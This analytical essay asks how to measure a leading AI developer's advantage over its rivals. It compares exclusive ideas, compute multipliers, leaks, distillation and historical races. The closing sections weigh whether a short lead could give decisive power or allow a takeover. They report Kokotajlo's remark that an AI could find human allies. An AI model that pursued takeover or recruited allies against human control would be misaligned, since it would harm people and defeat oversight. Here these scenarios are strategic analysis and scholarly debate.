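The value of an idea depends on what else a developer knows. The improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested would have made training 21.7 times as efficient if their separate gains had multiplied, but together they made it 7.9 times as efficient. Two ideas may remove the same waste, in which case a developer that already has one gains little from the other.

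An idea's value also depends on the size of the training run. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM is a factor of about 77 at 2017 computing budgets and 352 at 2023 budgets. A small developer that learns such a secret therefore gains less from it than a large one.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that this effect of scale was negligible, and its main model assumes that an idea saves the same share of computing power in small and large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues think the newer evidence conclusively rules out this assumption. But they suggest that researchers may have found ideas that suit large budgets because budgets were growing. If so, researchers might find other kinds once budgets stop growing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is more cautious about the effect of scale, partly because models have recently improved without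 much growth in training compute.

Scale also makes it hard to know which secrets are useful. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. A company's list of promising methods may therefore contain many that will fail. A company that has already found out which ones fail has an advantage that a count of useful ideas leaves out.

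### When each side has its own secrets

Suppose the leader has 90 secrets and its rival has 40 different ones, so the ideas lead is 50. If the rival stole all 90, it would be 40 ideas ahead. If the leader had instead kept 50 secrets and the rival none, the ideas lead would still be 50, but stealing them all would only bring the rival level.

The rival also doesn't need any particular one of the 90 ideas. It may reach the same performance another way, so a list of missing ideas can exaggerate how far behind it is.

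### Weighing ideas by the computing power they save

The main substitute for a count is the compute multiplier, the factor by which an idea cuts the computing power needed to reach a given performance. An idea with a multiplier of 3 lets a developer get the same result with a third of the computing power. Researchers often multiply computing power by the efficiency of the methods that use it to get "effective compute". If a developer's methods are three times as efficient as its rival's, a model it trains with 10²⁵ calculations will perform as well as one the rival trains with 3 × 10²⁵.

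With multipliers, a data recipe counts the same whether it is treated as one idea or forty, because the total efficiency gain is the same. A major idea also counts more than a minor one. If both sides have secrets, the leader's exclusive multiplier M is its gain from secrets divided by the rival's. For example, if the leader's secrets make it six times as efficient as public methods would and the rival's make it twice as efficient, M is 3.

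However, a multiplier needs a reference point. Gundlach and colleagues define the multiplier as a function of scale, f(C): if the old method needs C calculations to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C / f(C). They apply this to a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with increasing amounts of compute. These models' efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary transformers.

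The contribution of better methods also depends on the target level of performance. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that in image recognition, better methods seem to contribute little when the target is easy, since early designs can reach it with somewhat more computing power, but seem to contribute almost everything when the target is hard.

The sensible reference for measuring a lead is the follower's current methods at the scale on which the leader trains. M is then the multiple of the leader's computing power that the follower would need to match the leader's best model without learning anything new.

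To convert M into time, let g be the factor by which the follower's efficiency grows each year while its hardware stays the same. After T years its methods are g^T times as efficient as today. It has caught up when g^T equals M, so

T = ln M / ln g

This is the same division as T = G / r, with logarithms in place of numbers of ideas. If M is 3 and the follower's efficiency triples every year (g = 3), T is 12 months. With the same M, T is 7.4 months if g is 6 and 3.2 months if g is 60.

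Real followers also buy more chips. The computing power behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to figures that Gundlach and colleagues cite. If a follower's computing power grows at that rate and its efficiency triples each year, its effective compute grows 12.3-fold a year. It then makes up a multiplier of 3 in about five months. But if the leader also has five times as much computing power, the follower has to make up a factor of 15, which takes 13 months.

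### How fast does efficiency improve?

The conversion needs a value for g, and published estimates range from about 3 to 60. The highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. The ranges in brackets are as published, and they are not all of the same kind.

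| Source | What it covers | Yearly gain g | Time lead if M = 3, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 (1.5 to 64) | 12 (3 to 33) |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Mostly pre-training | 6 (2 to 50) | 7.4 (3 to 19) |
| Ho and colleagues, direct method | Mostly pre-training | 10 (2 to 400) | 5.7 (2 to 19) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10 (2 to 50) | 5.7 (3 to 19) |
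| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 16 | 4.8 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 60 | 3.2 |
| MIRI, overall view | Catch-up, next year | 20 (2 to 200) | 4.4 (2 to 19) |

Pre-training is the main phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The estimate of 3 leaves out later phases, such as training a model to reason, so it is probably too low for recent models. It is also based on the assumption that all companies are equally efficient at any given date, which makes it awkward to use for measuring a lead. Epoch AI acknowledges that this assumption is clearly false and could make the estimate much too high or too low.

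In their main approach, Ho and colleagues start with families of models that differ in size but use much the same methods. They use these families to estimate how much capability a given increase in computing power adds. They then attribute any improvement in other models that computing power can't explain to better methods. MIRI objects that the crucial first step relies on only 12 models, from three generations of Meta's Llama.

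MIRI uses a simpler method of its own. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, it finds the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to them. Depending on the score, the result ranges from a factor of 2 a year to about 30,000. The median is 16, and an average with hand-chosen weights is nearly 60.

In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader suspected that the high figures came from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which used a lot of computing power to reach their scores. MIRI repeated the calculation without them and got 16 and 44, and the reader withdrew the claim. Other objections still stand. Later models may be better tuned to the tests, and reasoning models do more of their computation after training, which makes training appear to need less computing power.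 Yet the reader's forecast for the following year, a 13-fold saving, was not far from MIRI's 20.

Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that three published rates measure different things, although all three show the cost of a given performance halving every six to eight months. Two are about training, and the third is about running models, where the paper attributes most of the saving to distillation.

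### Catching up and moving the frontier

The disagreement about g is partly about which kind of progress to measure. Catch-up progress reduces the compute needed to reach a known capability. It is fairly easy to measure from the dates, scores and training compute of existing models. Frontier progress uses better methods to raise the best performance anyone can reach with a given budget. Measuring it would require knowing, for example, how well a developer in 2020 would have done with today's budget and 2020 methods. Nobody ran that experiment, so researchers extrapolate from smaller models.

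*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that catch-up might be faster than progress at the frontier, because developers can distil a strong model into smaller ones once it exists. Rivals also learn from the strong model that the goal is achievable, and sometimes how to achieve it. Epoch AI's example of distillation is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of a larger one's abilities with 3% of the computing power. That is an efficiency multiplier of more than 30, but it doesn't help anyone build a model better than the original. However, extra computing power may bring rapidly diminishing returns at the frontier, which would make better methods especially valuable there. MIRI is unsure how strong this effect is.

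Catch-up rates are more relevant for a follower that wants to reach the leader's present position. But MIRI's rate follows whichever developer set the latest efficiency record, and no single follower is likely to set every record. The rate also depends on access to strong models. If the leader stopped letting outsiders use its best model, they could no longer distil it, and g would be lower.

A follower also benefits from published research, but the leader's competitors may stop publishing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets approach the frontier, assumes that everyone benefits from efficiency gains. It acknowledges that these developers' progress could slow substantially if companies keep their methods to themselves, but says they would still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared. If g fell from 3 to 1.5, a multiplier of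 3 would be worth 2.7 years instead of one.

### How much of the leaders' efficiency is secret?

The most direct attempt to measure M comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then split each model's result into four parts:

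log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period captures progress that all developers share, and the developer term captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better than their size would suggest. The remainder is specific to each model. To convert any of these effects into a compute multiplier, Mertens and colleagues calculate how much extra computing power would have raised the score by the same amount:

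multiplier = 10^(effect / 0.79)

Shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period. DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft and Nvidia were about 60 times as efficient. These differences between companies are large, but they matter less at the frontier. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models at the start and end of the data, and that was enough to explain the whole improvement. The difference between Meta's and OpenAI's developer effects contributed only about a tenth as much as the growth in compute.

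By contrast, the computing power that major developers' cheaper models needed to score 15% on the test fell 50-fold. Company know-how and shared progress contributed about equally to this drop.

These results are weak evidence about secrets. The developer effect includes data, fine-tuning, good engineering and help from stronger models, and it would be the same if the company published everything it knew. Microsoft and Nvidia top the ranking although neither led at the frontier. Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of how much computing power synthetic training data can save.

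Mertens and colleagues took the computing power of the leading closed models from estimates on LifeArchitect.ai, and they describe those estimates as very uncertain. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ calculations, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for the later Grok 4. If that figure is ten times too high, GPT-4.5 was ten times as efficient as the regression implies. They found the same main pattern after removing the 16 models with such estimates, but that check can't show how efficient the removed models were.

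The estimates are also statistically imprecise. Compared with small developers, OpenAI's developer effect corresponds to a multiplier of about 10, Anthropic's to 9 and xAI's to 13, but the standard errors are nearly as large as the effects. The usual 95% range for OpenAI's multiplier would run from 0.2 to about 550. Models from the same company also differ in efficiency by more than most companies do, with a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

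A comparison of OpenAI with Alibaba's Qwen team shows how much the estimated time lead depends on which models are included. In the full sample, OpenAI's methods are estimated to be 1.5 times as efficient as Qwen's. Among the larger models of major developers, the same calculation gives a factor of 24. If the follower's efficiency triples every year, OpenAI's exclusive multiplier corresponds to a lead of either four months or almost three years. The data also end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, so they don't cover the methods that matter most now.

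Some analysts doubt that secret ideas matter much. Kyle Dotterrer, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, argues that algorithmic ideas spread too quickly for anyone to hoard, and that the United States shouldn't treat its advantage as a stockpile. His examples include the transformer and the training of models on human feedback. But the inventors published these ideas, so they show how fast public knowledge spreads. He couldn't have included an idea that a company had successfully kept secret. Mertens and colleagues conclude that know-how may spread more slowly than people often assume.

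It is also unclear how much of M consists of ideas. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the gains that computing power doesn't explain, since most of them come from better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* tested this by combining successive public training recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with successive public data sets. Better data made a larger difference than better recipes, although the study calls it naive to conclude that work on the models hardly mattered. The experiment was fairly small and covered only publicly known methods, as OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* notes.

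Some of that data is for sale. According to Epoch AI, the data supplier Surge AI had revenue of over a billion dollars, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. A rival with enough money could buy similar data without learning any secrets, so the part of M that comes from purchased data is more like computing power than like exclusive ideas.

### What a count can still be used for

A developer can measure its own secrets much better than outsiders can. It could train one model with only public methods and another with everything it knows, then compare them to see how much computing power its secrets save together. Removing the secrets one at a time would show which ones most need protecting. The tests would have to be large, since a small one could miss a secret like the transformer. Even large tests would not measure the company's lead, because M also depends on what its rivals keep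 secret. An auditor or government agency with access to several developers could, in principle, compare their secrets.

A plain count is good enough in theoretical models such as Kokotajlo's. These models are used to work out whether a leader's exclusive knowledge grows or shrinks when everyone speeds up, which doesn't require knowing how many secrets the leader actually has.

Outsiders can only work backwards from the time lead. If a follower has as much computing power as the leader and needs six months to reach its present position, the leader's exclusive multiplier is

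M = g^0.5

which is 1.7 if g is 3, 2.4 if g is 6 and 7.7 if g is 60. This gives a rough idea of how much the leader's secrets might be worth, but a forecaster can't then use M as separate evidence for the six months.

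## How do exclusive ideas reach rivals, and is knowing them enough?

An idea stops being exclusive when its owner publishes it, when staff change jobs or talk about it, when a spy steals it, when a rival works it out from the product, or when someone else discovers it independently. The leader has full control only over publication. How quickly ideas spread by the other routes determines how many exclusive ideas the leader holds at any one time. That speed doesn't fully determine how long a rival needs to catch up, because the rival may know an idea but be unable to use it.

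### How fast companies learn each other's secrets

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how fast technological information reaches competitors. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Details of how a new product or process worked generally leaked within about a year. By the 1990s American manufacturers relied much more on secrecy to protect new products, so leaks may have slowed since Mansfield's study.

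Rivals still have to turn the information into a product. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, examined 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Legal imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long, from the start of the imitator's research to the launch of its product. Patents gave limited protection. For 23 of 33 patented products, they added less than 20% to the imitator's costs, and about 60% of the patented innovations had imitators within four years.

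Together, the two studies give a rough idea of a time lead in ordinary industry. If a product takes 36 months from the decision to develop it to its launch, a rival that hears of the decision after 12 to 18 months and needs another 25 months to imitate the product will launch one to seven months after the innovator. This assumes the rival starts as soon as it hears, and many don't. About 40% of the patented innovations had no imitator after four years.

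Studies that measure when companies use an idea find longer delays than studies that measure when companies hear of it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* tracks citations and puts the usual lag between firms at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A company may know about a method for years before building on it and publishing the result.

Much of this information travels by conversation. Von Hippel (1988) explains in *The Sources of Innovation* that engineers often need know-how too specialised to appear in any publication. Working it out alone takes time, so they ask other specialists, and those most likely to know are engineers at competing firms. Lambert (2026) describes the same habit in Silicon Valley in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, writing that people there accept that AI staff chat with friends about their models' latest technical secrets. He says Chinese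 developers deliberately share ideas and build on one another's work. If he is right, an American company's secrets may reach its neighbours well before they reach its Chinese competitors.

### Four years with spies and four years without

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Before the American test, Soviet spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed on a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. But the Soviet Union did not yet have the uranium and plutonium it needed, and the reactor that produced its plutonium started up only in June 1948. On the central design, the American ideas lead was close to zero in 1945, but the time lead was four years. Historians commonly estimate that the time lead would have been a year or two longer without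 the spying.

Public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, was discovered twice with no known leak. James Ellis had the idea in 1970 at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept this work secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in the United States, and in 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method as Cocks.

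GCHQ revealed its earlier work on public-key cryptography only in 1997. It had kept the work secret for 27 years, but the idea had been exclusive for only six years and Cocks's method for four. GCHQ could learn from the open literature that it had lost its lead. A company whose rivals also keep their ideas secret can't find out this way, and may go on believing that it is ahead on ideas that several others have already found.

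### From o1-preview to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, but it didn't publish the details and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On several benchmarks, R1 crossed thresholds that o1-preview had been the first to cross, and *How far behind are open models?* records a 4.3-month gap for each.

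This figure doesn't show how long OpenAI's method stayed secret. OpenAI must have had the method before September 2024, and DeepSeek may have been working on something similar before then. Every competitor also learned from the launch that the approach worked, so they didn't have to find out for themselves. The case was also unusually quick, since R1 came out when the gap between open and closed models was at its smallest.

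DeepSeek published its own method along with R1's parameters, whatever it had learned from OpenAI. According to the Modern War Institute, DeepSeek had recombined techniques from Western research, and within months other Chinese developers had built competitive models on its work. As with public-key cryptography, the public learned the idea from someone other than its first discoverer, because a leader that refuses to publish an idea can't stop a rival from publishing it.

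### Copying a model's answers

A follower can use distillation to shorten the time it needs to match a leader's model, without learning any of the leader's methods. It sends the stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The answers may contain worked solutions to difficult problems, which are expensive to get any other way. But the follower can't learn from them how the stronger model was trained, what data it learned from or which experiments failed.

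In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this on a large scale. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US Congress earlier that month. Both companies compete with the developers they accused and have an interest in tighter rules. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much they improved the Chinese models.

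Lambert, who works on open models, thinks distillation probably explains much of how they keep up. But he expects it to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own attempts at a task rather than by imitating a teacher. He still expects open models to stay close to the frontier in programming, because public code is plentiful and a computer can check whether a program works. A follower can therefore train its model to program without a stronger model to copy.

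A leaked parameter file is a more extreme case because it transfers the whole capability at once. According to the Modern War Institute, after Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outside developers took only weeks to produce versions that followed instructions, handled images or needed less memory. Anyone with the file had caught up with that model on the same day, but they would still have needed methods, data and chips to build the next one.

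### Do leaks speed up when research does?

Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up far less than research, even though he thought spying would be more rewarding than at any time in history. He argued that spies would still have to get jobs and work their way up through an organisation, and that AI might improve the defences against spies as much as it improved their tools.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. It assumes that the follower gets new ideas only through leaks and can use them immediately, and that every secret leaks after the same delay.

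| | New secrets per month | Delay before a secret leaks | Ideas lead | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 10 | 12 months | 120 | 12 months |
| Research 10 times as fast, leaks unchanged | 100 | 12 months | 1,200 | 12 months |
| Research 10 times as fast, leaks twice as fast | 100 | 6 months | 600 | 6 months |
| Research and leaks both 10 times as fast | 100 | 1.2 months | 120 | 5 weeks |

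If leaks don't speed up, the leader stays a year ahead and holds ten times as many secrets as before. If they speed up as much as research does, the number of secrets stays the same and the time lead nearly disappears. Kokotajlo's assumption is between these, closest to the case where leaks become twice as fast. In that case, the leader holds five times as many secrets as before but is only half a year ahead.

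The main weakness in using slow leaks to argue for long leads is that the calculation leaves out rediscovery, which is bound to speed up if rivals' own research does. If public research on cryptography had been ten times as fast in the 1970s, outsiders might have matched Ellis's idea in about seven months instead of six years, without any leak. If rivals' research speeds up, even a company that stops every leak can't expect its secrets to last as long as they do now.

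One of Kokotajlo's readers suggested that a team stealing a leader's code during a fast takeoff may not have time to become as skilled with it as the people who wrote it. The code might be out of date within months, whereas a thief during the Industrial Revolution had decades to learn how to use a stolen design. Another reader replied that automated testing would make stolen code faster to understand, although engineers might still need time to develop an intuition for it.

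Imitation can become much faster over time. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured the time between launch and the entry of later competitors for 46 major product innovations. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. They attribute the drop largely to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, helped by growing markets.

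American output per person grew by about 2% a year over the same century, without any tenfold acceleration, so entry became faster even though progress in general did not. This is evidence against treating the delay as a constant, but it doesn't show that faster research causes faster leaks, because much else changed in those decades, including the number of trained engineers available to hire.

### Knowing the idea without having the skill

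Weapons, by contrast, seem to have become much harder to imitate. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, argue in *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018) that this has been true of the best weapons since the late nineteenth century, because they have become much more complex. Their evidence comes from Germany's attempt to match the British navy between 1890 and 1915 and China's attempt to copy American stealth fighters.

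China had foreign investment, foreign trade and extensive spying on its side, as Andrea Gilli pointed out in an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*. These advantages should have made it easier for China to catch up. According to the Gillis' Washington Post article, *Is China’s Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019), China had reportedly stolen over 50 terabytes of data on American stealth fighters, radars, missiles and engines in 15 years. It had been working on fighter engines since the 1980s and had spent more than 20 billion dollars on them in a decade, but its most advanced engines were still exploding in ground tests in 2019. China showed its J-20 stealth fighter with home-built engines in 2021, so the delay was long but not permanent.

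Much of the missing knowledge was tacit, meaning skill that people have but haven't written down. War on the Rocks' *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* quotes the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." For example, an imperfection of a tenth of a millimetre can make a jet engine stall, and the people who know how to avoid this may never have recorded how they do it.

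An organisation can even lose its own knowledge of this kind. When the US Navy began to refurbish the nuclear warheads on its Trident missiles in the 1990s, nobody could make Fogbank, a material the warheads needed. The people who had produced it in the 1980s had retired or moved on without leaving the necessary records. The Navy spent 69 million dollars and more than a decade reproducing it, as The Washington Post reports. The Post also reports that the Soviet Union stole blueprints of the supersonic airliner Concorde but made little progress with them because its metallurgy wasn't good enough.

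The Gillis found that stolen information helps most when the thief has only one or a few problems left to solve. That last stretch can be expensive. Engineers on the F-117 stealth aircraft estimated that the final 10% of the work accounted for 40% of the cost. If AI is similar, a leak will help a close follower far more than a distant one. Nelson and Phelps used a catch-up equation with the opposite assumption, that a follower learns faster the further behind it is. That may be true only of followers that already have the staff and equipment to use what they learn.

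Some of the contrast between the two cases may come from the weapons chosen rather than the century. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that the British battleship HMS Dreadnought mostly combined existing technologies in a new way, whereas stealth required new research. Precision-guided weapons would be a closer modern equivalent, and China seems to have mastered them better than stealth. The article adds that Japan and the United States had the idea of an all-big-gun battleship before Britain did but built theirs more slowly, so Britain finished first.

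The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) notes that stealth has spread very slowly, even though the physics behind it dates from the nineteenth century. Leads in AI may be shorter, because an exact copy of a trained model's parameter file performs as well as the original, whereas someone who copies a jet engine's blueprint still has to make the blades. Making advanced chips is more like making jet engines, and so perhaps are very large training runs, in which experienced staff have to judge which small experiments will still work at full scale. The Modern War Institute also holds that adapting a model to an organisation's needs depends largely on tacit knowledge.

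### Christiano's objections to hoarding

In 2019 Christiano argued that Kokotajlo's model gave ideas too large a role. He thought AI progress came mostly from computing power, energy, data and ordinary software, and less from insights that a few brilliant people share in conversation. He expected this to become more true as AI became a larger part of the economy. If he is right, a company that knows the most would still fall behind one that can buy more chips.

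Christiano also thought the model was wrong about which projects can use which ideas. In the earlier illustration, ten projects each find ten ideas a year. The hoarder gains 100 ideas a year and the others gain 90, but only because those nine publish everything. He expected companies to keep their ideas private and sell one another the use of them. If the nine trade among themselves and the tenth refuses to take part, each of the nine still gains 90 ideas a year, but the hoarder gains only its own 10. It would have to sell something to buy the use of the rest.

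Kokotajlo replied that a project can do without sales for a few years, and that armed forces routinely keep technology to themselves. He expected a company that seemed close to human-level AI to have no trouble finding rich investors. He also thought the leader could learn its rivals' secrets more easily than they could learn the leader's, because one company can guard a secret better than the rest of the economy can. Lambert's account of engineers chatting after work suggests that companies are worse at keeping secrets than Kokotajlo assumed.

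The discussion did change Kokotajlo's mind about funding. If AI makes the economy grow very fast, investors who can afford the leading project one year will be poor compared with those who fund its competitors the next. He accepted that a hoarder's lead would then shrink along with its share of funding, even while it still knew more than anyone else. Its ideas lead would be large while its time lead fell, but he had not yet noticed that he was confusing the two.

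Christiano thought a government could get around this problem by taxing the whole AI industry and spending the revenue on a secret project, whose budget would then grow as fast as the industry. A reader suggested that a company could also sell the use of its ideas without giving the ideas away, as Google does with its search engine. Developers of closed models now do this by charging for access through their own servers. This answers much of Christiano's objection about trade, since a company can earn money from its secrets and still keep them. The accusations of distillation suggest that such sales still help competitors to catch up.

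Christiano's point about computing power is harder to answer. Kokotajlo suggested that one project might have more of it than the others. Christiano replied that a project with more than everyone else combined would account for so much of the world's spending that it would look like a coalition of states rather than a company. Kokotajlo had meant only that the project would have more than any single competitor. But a project ahead for that reason has a lead in chips, which it would keep even if it published all its ideas.

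### How much of the American lead is computing power?

The physics of nuclear fission has been in textbooks for generations, yet only nine countries have ever built a nuclear weapon. The Modern War Institute attributes this to the difficulty of getting enriched uranium and precision equipment. It considers chips, which are commercial products made in growing numbers, much harder to withhold. In December 2025 the US government allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. At the time, 18 of the world's 20 largest AI computing clusters mainly used chips of that generation. A single export decision can therefore shrink a lead based on chips.

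For now the difference in spending is large. The largest American cloud companies spend about five times as much on AI as their Chinese counterparts, according to the same essay. Suppose this gives the leading American developers five times as much computing power for training, and that a Chinese developer's effective compute grows 12.3-fold a year, as in the earlier example. With equally good methods, the Chinese developer would need

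T = ln 5 / ln 12.3 = 0.64 years

or about eight months to catch up, which is at least as long as most published estimates of the lag. Differences in computing power alone could thus account for it, and the American companies would not need a single useful secret to be that far ahead.

The leading developers may still have many secrets. Chinese developers may make up for not knowing them with distillation and their own ideas, and spending by cloud companies is only a rough guide to the size of a training run. But we can't treat a time lead as evidence of an ideas lead until we remove the effect of computing power.

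Lambert is surprised that the gap has stayed at about six months. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have vastly more resources for training and research than the makers of open models, so he and many other experts would have expected it to widen. He suggests that performance may rise only with the logarithm of computing power, so that each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. In that case, a developer with ten times the budget would stay about the same number of points ahead as both budgets grew. How many months the follower needs to reach the leader's current level depends on how fast its budget grows and its methods improve.

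### Four combinations

Ideas leads and time leads occur in every combination. The sizes of the ideas leads in the table are judgements about how important the secrets were, because nobody can count the secrets. The OpenAI entry assumes that DeepSeek did not already have a similar method in September 2024. Moonshot AI and Alibaba are in the table because Chinese developers share so many ideas and the two companies' best models released by August 2026 were less than one ECI point apart.

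| | Long time lead | Short time lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Large ideas lead** | GCHQ in 1973, with a secret method of public-key cryptography that outsiders took four years to find | OpenAI in September 2024, with an unpublished recipe for reasoning models, 4.3 months before R1 reached several of the same scores |
| **Small ideas lead** | The United States in 1945, four years ahead of a Soviet Union that already had the design of the bomb | Moonshot AI over Alibaba in the summer of 2026, by roughly three weeks of progress at the frontier's recent pace |

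## Which measure shows whether a lead gives decisive power?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, but it never gained control over the Soviet Union. In the discussion of KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide to one chapter of philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, readers debated whether it could have. One reader thought the United States could have bombed Soviet cities and quickly replaced the few bombs it had. Another replied that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

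Some forecasters think a lead of a few months could be enough for decisive power in AI, which is surprising if four years with such a weapon were not clearly enough. They disagree about what turns a lead into power. It could be the length of the lead relative to the transition, its length adjusted for the pace of progress, the number of exclusive ideas, or an economic process that makes an early lead grow by itself.

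### A takeoff shorter than the lead

Bostrom compares the leading project's time lead over its nearest rival with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence, where it far outperforms people in almost every field. If the takeoff is shorter than the lead, the leader finishes before the rival starts and is for a while the only project with a superintelligence. If the takeoff is much longer than the lead, several projects go through it at the same time.

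To find a typical gap, Bostrom looked at earlier technology races, including those for bombs and spaceflight. In KatjaGrace's summary, the leaders were a few months to a few years ahead. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957 and the United States launched its own less than four months later, whereas the Soviet atomic bomb came four years after the American one. A takeoff of a few weeks would fit into either gap, but a takeoff of two years would fit only into the gap for the bomb.

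Bostrom adds that a leader may end up far ahead even when the takeoffs overlap, if they accelerate. Suppose a project's capability doubles in six months, then in three months, then in six weeks, and so on, for a total of one year. A rival starts three months later. When the leader completes its tenth doubling, just before the end of the year, it is 1,024 times as capable as when it started, while the rival is only about four times as capable as when it started. If the ten doublings had each taken the same time, the rival would have been two and a half doublings behind, making the leader only 5.7 times as capable. The lead is a quarter of the takeoff in both cases. Bostrom's comparison can therefore show whether two takeoffs overlap, but not how far apart overlapping projects will be.

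Christiano disagreed with Bostrom in a short reply that KatjaGrace published with her guide. He argued that new technologies usually spread worldwide because they become more useful as more people use them, so their inventors sell them. A team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a company that spends 50 billion dollars a year would need a 200-fold jump, which is more plausible but still enormous.

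One reader objected that a project doesn't need to outproduce the world if it can overpower the part that matters, such as the armies, or steal what others produce. Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than to let the company steal theirs. But he accepted that a sudden change in what is valuable could have the same effect as a jump in productivity. If AI research quickly became the most important resource in the world, a company that had held 0.01% of the world's resources could then hold 90%.

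### Thirty years at a faster pace

Kokotajlo adjusted the lead for the pace of progress, so his 30-year lead in the industrial era became 0.3 to 3 years in a soft takeoff. Besides the warships that became obsolete within a decade, he cited military aircraft. He thought planes 30 years newer than their opponents would be limited only by how much ammunition they could carry.

However, a side that wins dogfights can still lose the war. One of Kokotajlo's readers pointed to the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. Most of the serious weapons in the country dated from the war against the Soviet Union, which had ended in 1989, and the reader considered the technological gap very close to 30 years. The invasion was still a political defeat. Kokotajlo agreed about Afghanistan but wasn't sure what it implied for AI.

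Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the 1991 Gulf War in a similar way in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He puts the American-led coalition 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, destroying more than 3,000 tanks and losing 31. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

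At ten times the normal pace, a three-year lead is worth 30 years of normal progress, but a one-year lead is worth only ten. The lower end of Aschenbrenner's range therefore requires progress at least 20 times as fast as normal. The Gulf War is also a limited test. The ground war followed more than five weeks of air attacks, and the coalition aimed only to free Kuwait, not to rule Iraq or the world.

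Kokotajlo's figure also comes from large countries. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, so it would have to double 17 times to match the rest of the world. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés had an even smaller share of Mexico's income and population when he landed there, yet he ruled the country three years later. Francisco Pizarro soon did the same in Peru.

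In the discussion of KatjaGrace's guide, readers pointed out that European diseases weakened the Aztecs and Incas and that many local rebels joined the Spanish. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find human allies too. That may be true, but the conquests are still poor evidence that a lead of any particular number of years is decisive, because allies and epidemics may have mattered more than the size of the technological lead.

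### Does power follow the ideas lead?

After Kokotajlo published his correction in 2021, a reader asked whether the ability to take over would depend on the ideas lead rather than the time lead. He answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky".

Kokotajlo's adjustment for pace turns the time lead back into an ideas lead. His thresholds are a lead of 30 years at 30 ideas a year, three years at 300, and 0.3 years at 3,000. Each equals 900 ideas, so his rule in effect requires 900 exclusive ideas for a takeover, whatever the pace.

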